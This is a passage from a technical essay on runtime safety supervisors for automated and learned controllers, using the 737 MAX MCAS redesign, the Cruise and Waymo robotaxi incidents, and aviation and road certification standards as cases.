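The larger movement made the pilot's reaction time matter much more. At 0.27 degrees per second, a 0.6-degree movement ends after 2.2 seconds, before a typical pilot has reacted, so reacting slowly makes the outcome no worse. With a 2.5-degree maximum, a pilot who reacts in four seconds stops the stabiliser at 1.1 degrees, but if the pilot takes 10 seconds, it moves the full 2.5 degrees.

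The assumption about pilots also influenced the choice of sensors. According to AIN (2020), the US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing's engineers used a single sensor because the company's analysis had not rated the risk as catastrophic. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, another employee answered a similar question by writing that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty. This was wrong because MCAS could not detect a reading that was plausible but false.

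*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigator NTSB, examined how crews respond to several alerts at once. It concluded that the accident pilots' responses did not match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments, and that FAA guidance gave no clear direction on multiple alerts. A pilot who reacts to an isolated trim fault in four seconds may take much longer when the stall warning is sounding and the airspeed displays disagree.

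The pilots also knew little about the system. In March 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual. The official who approved the request did not know that Boeing had just expanded the system. A cockpit alert that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge.

Boeing had already built a more limited version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. The table compares that version with the 737 MAX's, before and after the changes the FAA approved in November 2020.

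| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as first certified | 737 MAX after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One per flight | Two, with a comparison |
| Activations | One at a time, no repeats | Repeats after the pilot trims | One per high-angle event |
| Limit on movement | Small enough for pilots to counter easily | Up to 2.5° per activation | Up to 2.5° per event, with a further limit on the total |
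| Pulling back on the column | Turns MCAS off | Does not stop MCAS | Can always counter MCAS |

### How the redesign limits the total

The new software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The FAA explains that the threshold has to allow for sensor tolerances and for differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, so the software does not select one. Disabling MCAS has little downside because the aircraft rarely enters the conditions that MCAS was built for.

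A second check handles smaller errors. The software takes the median of the two current sensor readings and its previous output. If the previous output was 4 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 8, it uses 4. A single oscillating sensor therefore has little effect.

The comparison can still miss a fault, because two sensors that are wrong by the same amount will agree. And if the software detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS continues with the other alone. The limits on movement therefore have to hold even when the trigger is wrong, and they should do the same when the trigger is learned.

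After one activation, MCAS cannot activate again until the angle of attack has fallen below the threshold. If a pilot trims during an activation, MCAS pauses and may resume, but it cannot move the stabiliser nose-down by more than 2.5 degrees in total during the event. A separate check disables MCAS if the stabiliser's position differs by a set amount from its position at the first activation. At that point, the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

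That reference position resets only after a minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold, so a rapid series of activations counts towards a single total. If the cumulative limit reset after every activation, it would be no better than the original one.

The two flight control computers also check each other's trim commands. If one computer's commands differ from the other's calculation for a total of one second, the other computer takes over. At MCAS's rate, the stabiliser moves about 0.3 degrees in that time. The FAA had decided that safe flight after a stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the pilots complete a procedure.

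Boeing said the changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". The design supports that claim for a single faulty sensor, because those conditions could recur only if the comparison, the activation limit and the total limit all failed. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests and ran about 50 hours of its own. Those hours are too few to establish a very low failure rate, but the tests that simulated a false high reading or a computer fault checked whether the limits worked when needed.

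### Where the investigators disagreed

The Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design and certification shortcomings, airline maintenance and pilot errors (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The House Transportation Committee put far more weight on Boeing's decisions and the FAA's oversight, partly because it was investigating the company and the regulator. Maintenance and pilot errors contributed, but an override layer has to tolerate both, because many of each will occur in a fleet that is in service for decades.

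Boeing had certified the MAX as a modified 737, which exempted parts of it from newer rules. Experts consistently told a special committee set up by the transport department that treating it as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", and the House committee thought a fresh certification might have exposed how MCAS interacted with other systems.

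The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a position between these two. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for modified aircraft, and that this process handled individual changes well but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects, their interactions or the demands on pilots. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash had likewise found gaps in Boeing's documents but no breach of the rules.

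With MCAS, the danger came from how the new software combined with an old sensor, an old trim system and a pilot following old habits. This is the most useful of the findings for anyone adding an override layer to a trusted machine, because engineers may be tempted to examine only the layer when the rest of the machine has a good record.

### A fallback that started from the wrong state

When something goes wrong, a driverless car tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as standing at the roadside. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. The robotaxi stopped, then wrongly moved off to reach a minimal risk condition while she was trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Luu's account of the law firm report that Cruise commissioned.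 She survived with injuries.

Cruise also hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. The IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's findings. Before the first collision, the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. After the robotaxi hit her, its software classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong.

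Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes the company as saying that the collision detection system could make a car try to pull over when it should have stayed still.

Most of the technical explanation therefore comes from Cruise or from experts it paid. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. This is a good reason for caution about the report's account of corporate conduct. Exponent's findings are easier to accept because they count against Cruise's software and are consistent with the recall.

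Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions, since a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. Suppose staying put has a cost c and dragging a trapped person has a cost H. If p is the probability that someone is trapped, pulling over is the better choice only when

p · H < c

If H is 1,000 times c, the car should move only when p is below 0.1 per cent. When a car has just hit something and cannot locate a pedestrian it was tracking moments earlier, p is far higher than that.

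The software used its classification of the impact to decide whether to move, so misclassifying the impact also led it to choose the wrong fallback. A separate rule could have kept the car still after any collision in which a nearby pedestrian was unaccounted for, whichever side the impact seemed to come from. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane unnecessarily, but that is much less harmful than moving when the car should have stayed still.

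A limit on speed or acceleration would not have made the Cruise pull-over safe, because dragging someone at walking pace is still dangerous. A Simplex backup must operate safely starting from any state in which it may take over, and pulling over is not safe when a person is under the car.

An incomplete accident record can also mislead a regulator. An account of this crash that ended at the first stop would have made the fallback look successful. Cruise acknowledges that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly on the grounds that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when the two met the morning after the crash.

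### When a whole fleet asks for help

Two years later, robotaxis from another company, Waymo, had nearly the opposite problem in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

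Waymo's cars had a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, but the outage caused a spike in requests and delayed the responses.

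Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises that to 60 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take seven and a half minutes to reach the front. If the cars asked half as often, the staff would receive 30 requests a minute and there would be no backlog.

Serious disruption is therefore possible even with a high success rate. If 99 per cent of crossings had gone smoothly, there would still have been about 70 failures alongside the 7,000 successes, and one stationary car can block a junction. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the remote system treats each car separately.

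The power cut also hit the mobile phone network, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests, but a weak connection could also delay a car that needs an answer before it can move. The same event may make a car need help and prevent it from getting that help, much as one bad sensor on the 737 MAX both activated MCAS and confused the pilots.

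As the blackout continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Staying still was the problem here, so pulling over was the right fallback, but the Cruise car should have stayed still. The right choice depends on the car's surroundings, so a car needs more than one fallback and a reliable way to choose between them.

Waymo then began updating its software to give its cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports. Cars with data showing that a whole district has lost power should send fewer requests about dark traffic lights, but the update won't help in emergencies it doesn't cover.

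Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should respond by requiring proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. Since testing one car at one dark junction cannot provide that proof, the operator would have to simulate hundreds of cars requesting help at once, with blocked roads and a failing phone network, and show that the cars could still clear a path for fire engines.

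## What standards and regulators ask of a supervised learned controller

Koopman's call for proof leaves open what a regulator should accept as proof. Aviation has the most detailed answers, but they differ. The ASTM F3269 standard allows an unverified controller to fly under a verified supervisor, while the rules regulators are drafting for machine learning put most of their requirements on the learned part itself.

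### Failure rates too low to test

The more harm a failure could do, the less often aviation regulators permit it to occur. Engineers develop each function to an assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, which determines how rigorously they must specify, review and test it. The table gives the usual limits for large aircraft and the failure-free hours needed to demonstrate each one with 95 per cent confidence.

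| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, that probability must be no more than 0.05:

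exp(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 3/λ (approximately)

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log enough hours for level C in about five weeks and enough for level A in 1,000 years. One failure during that time would raise the level A requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a significant software change would restart the count of hours.

Even in simulation, showing that a learned controller rarely fails can take years of computing. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, tests a neural network that uses a camera to help steer an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails would take three million simulated runs. At about three minutes each, they would take 17 years on one computer. More computers would shorten the wait, but the result would still apply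 only to the simulated runway.

For conventional software, engineers rely on evidence about how they built it, tracing the code to written requirements and checking that the tests exercise all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why this works badly for neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. A single test can exercise every neuron, so complete coverage provides almost no evidence that the network behaves correctly.

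### Four trusted components around an untrusted one

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), offers a way around this. It is voluntary guidance that an applicant can use to make a case to an aviation authority. The committee wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but allows its use on crewed ones.

It calls the untrusted controller the complex function. This can be a neural network, or an ordinary product whose maker won't release the source code. Four components surround it:

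- The input manager checks sensor data for consistency and passes on only data that the other components can trust.
- The safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and decides which controller should be in charge.
- The switch connects the chosen controller to the aircraft.
- The recovery function, which is the backup controller, keeps the aircraft safe when the monitor calls on it.

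All four components must be "assured", meaning that the designer has enough evidence of their reliability. ASTM leaves the required level to a separate safety assessment. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, state in their paper *ASTM F3269* that the four components need the level that the complex function would have needed by itself. If a faulty autopilot could destroy the aircraft, its supervisor must meet level A. Engineers therefore produce the usual evidence for simpler software instead of for the network, where nobody can produce it.

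Wherever the complex function may operate, the standard also requires the designer to provide a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must develop it or prohibit operation there. For instance, a drone that can only recover by landing immediately should not fly over a lake. The same rule would have required the Cruise robotaxi to have a fallback that was safe with a person under the car.

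The monitor must hand over control early enough to allow for every delay and the recovery itself, as in the example of the sinking F-16. ASTM F3269 leaves the applicant to choose the limits, the thresholds and the methods inside each component, and it does not cover hardware and software integration. Nagarajan and colleagues say the group regarded detailed design rules as too prescriptive. They also call for more research on what to do when several monitors disagree. F3269 is therefore a good list of what an applicant must prove, but the applicant still has to work out how to prove it.

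The standard permits learning in service, and one of its worked examples is an autopilot that keeps learning as it flies. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the supervisor intervenes. The pilot, as a second backup, can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The revision also aimed to let designers upgrade a complex function after certification without repeating most of the work.

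### A neural controller and the military's criteria

MIL-HDBK-516C is the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria. It assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, work out how a neural controller could meet the criteria if a safety filter based on control barrier functions edits its commands. The handbook's reasoning has the form

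verified controller + verified vehicle → safe aircraft

and theirs has the form

simpler checks on the controller + verified filter + simpler checks on the vehicle → safe aircraft

They found two criteria in the handbook's sections on system safety and computer systems that a complex network could not practically meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 calls for engineers to evaluate whether software contributes to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 calls for a plan to verify all of the system's functions.

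For these two, Rowanhill and colleagues wrote an assurance argument, a tree with a main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. The main claim is that the control system stays safe even when the network proposes an unsafe command. It depends on four others:

1. Every command from the network passes through the filter.
2. The filter outputs only commands that satisfy the safety constraints.
3. The filter's algorithm can reliably find such a command in time.
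4. The barrier functions represent the constraints correctly, and the filter can satisfy all of them together.

Like the proof for predictive safety filters, the argument works step by step, so it holds only if the aircraft starts in the safe set and the model that predicts the next step is sound.

The researchers count 51 pieces of evidence needed for the argument. Eleven are proofs or other mathematical analyses, and much of the rest concerns models and simulations. The evidence for the barrier functions includes limits on disturbances, records of control delays, expert reviews and an authority's approval of each safety constraint. For the braking filter described earlier, engineers would have to justify the figure of 6 m/s² on every road the car might use and document how long the brakes take to respond.

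Rowanhill and colleagues consider the argument sufficient for criterion 15.2.3 but only partly sufficient for 14.3.3, because the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. For example, a filter that prevents collisions does not stop the network from using up all the fuel. The main claim also assumes that the actuators carry out the filter's commands correctly.

This is a convincing plan for a certification case, but it is not yet a case for any aircraft. The researchers used an abstract design, so a manufacturer would still have to gather the 51 items. The researchers also ran out of time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour.

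### Aviation rules in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects.

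EASA (2026) classifies AI systems by the human's role. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and would include an override layer with a pilot aboard. Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. The proposed rules cover the first two levels, and EASA is basing them on guidance from 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this guidance does not yet fully address reinforcement learning, which engineers used to train many of the override layers in earlier sections. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June covers both reinforcement learning and Level 3.

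The FAA assesses AI case by case. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which does, and limits initial approvals to the first kind. As a trial, Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed with Collins on the evidence it would need, without relaxing the requirements for the network. The trial provided useful experience with the paperwork, but because this network only gives advice, it is little guide to how the FAA would treat one that moves the control surfaces.

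Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE has since listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA has reservations about the draft's focus on how engineers develop a network rather than on how the finished network performs.

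| Document | Learned part | Monitor and fallback | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Needs no assurance of its own | Both assured to the level that the safety assessment sets | Permitted |
| EASA's guidance and proposal | Evidence on data, training, robustness and performance; no level A or B at first | Extra safeguards where that evidence falls short; a workable human role, including override and recovery | Not accepted at first |
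| FAA roadmap | Evidence agreed for each project | Existing safety processes unless clearly inadequate | Excluded from initial approvals |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | A controlled process for data, training and verification, at levels C and D | Mostly the existing system safety assessment | Assumes that training ends before installation |

### Road vehicles

Road rules focus on what the vehicle does. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane while the driver remains available. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds and then slows to a stop, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². Its requirements are the same whether or not the software is learned. The UN's broader text on automated driving systems also covers driverless vehicles, and relies on a safety case, manufacturer audits, tests and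 in-service monitoring.

Another UN rule, Regulation No. 156, requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system before they release it. A network that changed its own weights on the road would bypass that assessment, so learning in service is hard to reconcile with the rule.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives carmakers guidance on AI and builds on ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. ISO 26262's strictest target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. That target does not cover errors a neural network makes when the hardware is working, such as misreading a scene. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses these errors through an assurance argument, supported by evidence about the training data, tests, system design and behaviour in service.

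### How much a supervisor can save

Supporters of runtime assurance argue that a verified supervisor removes the need for most verification of the learned part. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may behave unexpectedly, but says the architecture can keep this from affecting safety. The supporters' best practical example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that learned controllers flew in dogfights. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's safety system monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot, called the learned controllers "completely unproven robots" but said that every test had been no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

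The X-62A's safety system, however, dates from the late 1990s, and its final backup is a trained test pilot. An uncrewed aircraft would at first have neither a safety system with such a long history nor a pilot as backup. Even Hobbs and colleagues, who favour runtime assurance, say it does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

A simple estimate shows why. If the learned part issues r dangerous commands per hour and the supervisor fails to stop a share m of them, then

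accident rate = r · m

The next table shows how reliable the supervisor must be to keep the rate at one per billion hours, and how many consecutive test challenges it must pass to demonstrate that reliability with 95 per cent confidence.

| Dangerous commands | Share the supervisor may miss | Challenges to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
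| 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

If each simulated challenge takes three minutes, 100 computers would need about six days to run the challenges in the last row, 20 months for the middle row and 170 years for the first. It is also feasible to show that the learned part issues fewer than one dangerous command per 10,000 hours, which takes 30,000 hours of testing without such a command. A modest amount of testing on the learned part therefore makes it far easier to demonstrate that the supervisor does its task. This assumes that the simulated challenges resemble the dangerous commands that would occur in service.

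A mathematical proof can do better than testing, because a supervisor that provably stops every dangerous command has m = 0 whatever the learned part does. But this holds only while the proof's assumptions do, and a single fault can both break them and cause a dangerous command. Suppose one dangerous command in 1,000 comes from a sensor fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting the danger. Then even at one dangerous command per 10,000 hours, the accident rate is one in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit. F3269's input manager is meant to catch such faults, but it needs independent information to compare. The monitor described by He and Schumann has no access to the aircraft's true position on the runway, so it uses signals from the navigation system as well as the camera network's estimates.

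The backup must also be more reliable if the monitor intervenes often. Suppose the monitor hands over once every 10 hours, counting false alarms, and the backup mishandles one handover in a million. The accident rate from handovers alone is one per 10 million hours. To reduce it to one per billion hours, engineers must either make the backup a hundred times more reliable or cut handovers to one every 1,000 hours. The 2017 edition of F3269 treated repeated recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly, and told manufacturers to minimise false alarms.

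EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" as a backup is not enough unless that person has a realistic role, training and a way to recover. The 737 MAX crews had a way to disable MCAS, but Boeing had overestimated how quickly they would use it.

ARP4754A, the aviation industry's guide to developing aircraft systems, allows different assurance levels for independent functions that guard against the same catastrophic failure. If one is developed to level A, the other can be as low as level C, unless its own failures would require a higher level. A learned controller with a level A supervisor would therefore still need level C evidence. This is stricter than F3269, which does not require such evidence, but the rules now being developed could accommodate it, since ED-324's first edition will cover levels up to C and EASA's initial exclusion applies only to levels A and B.
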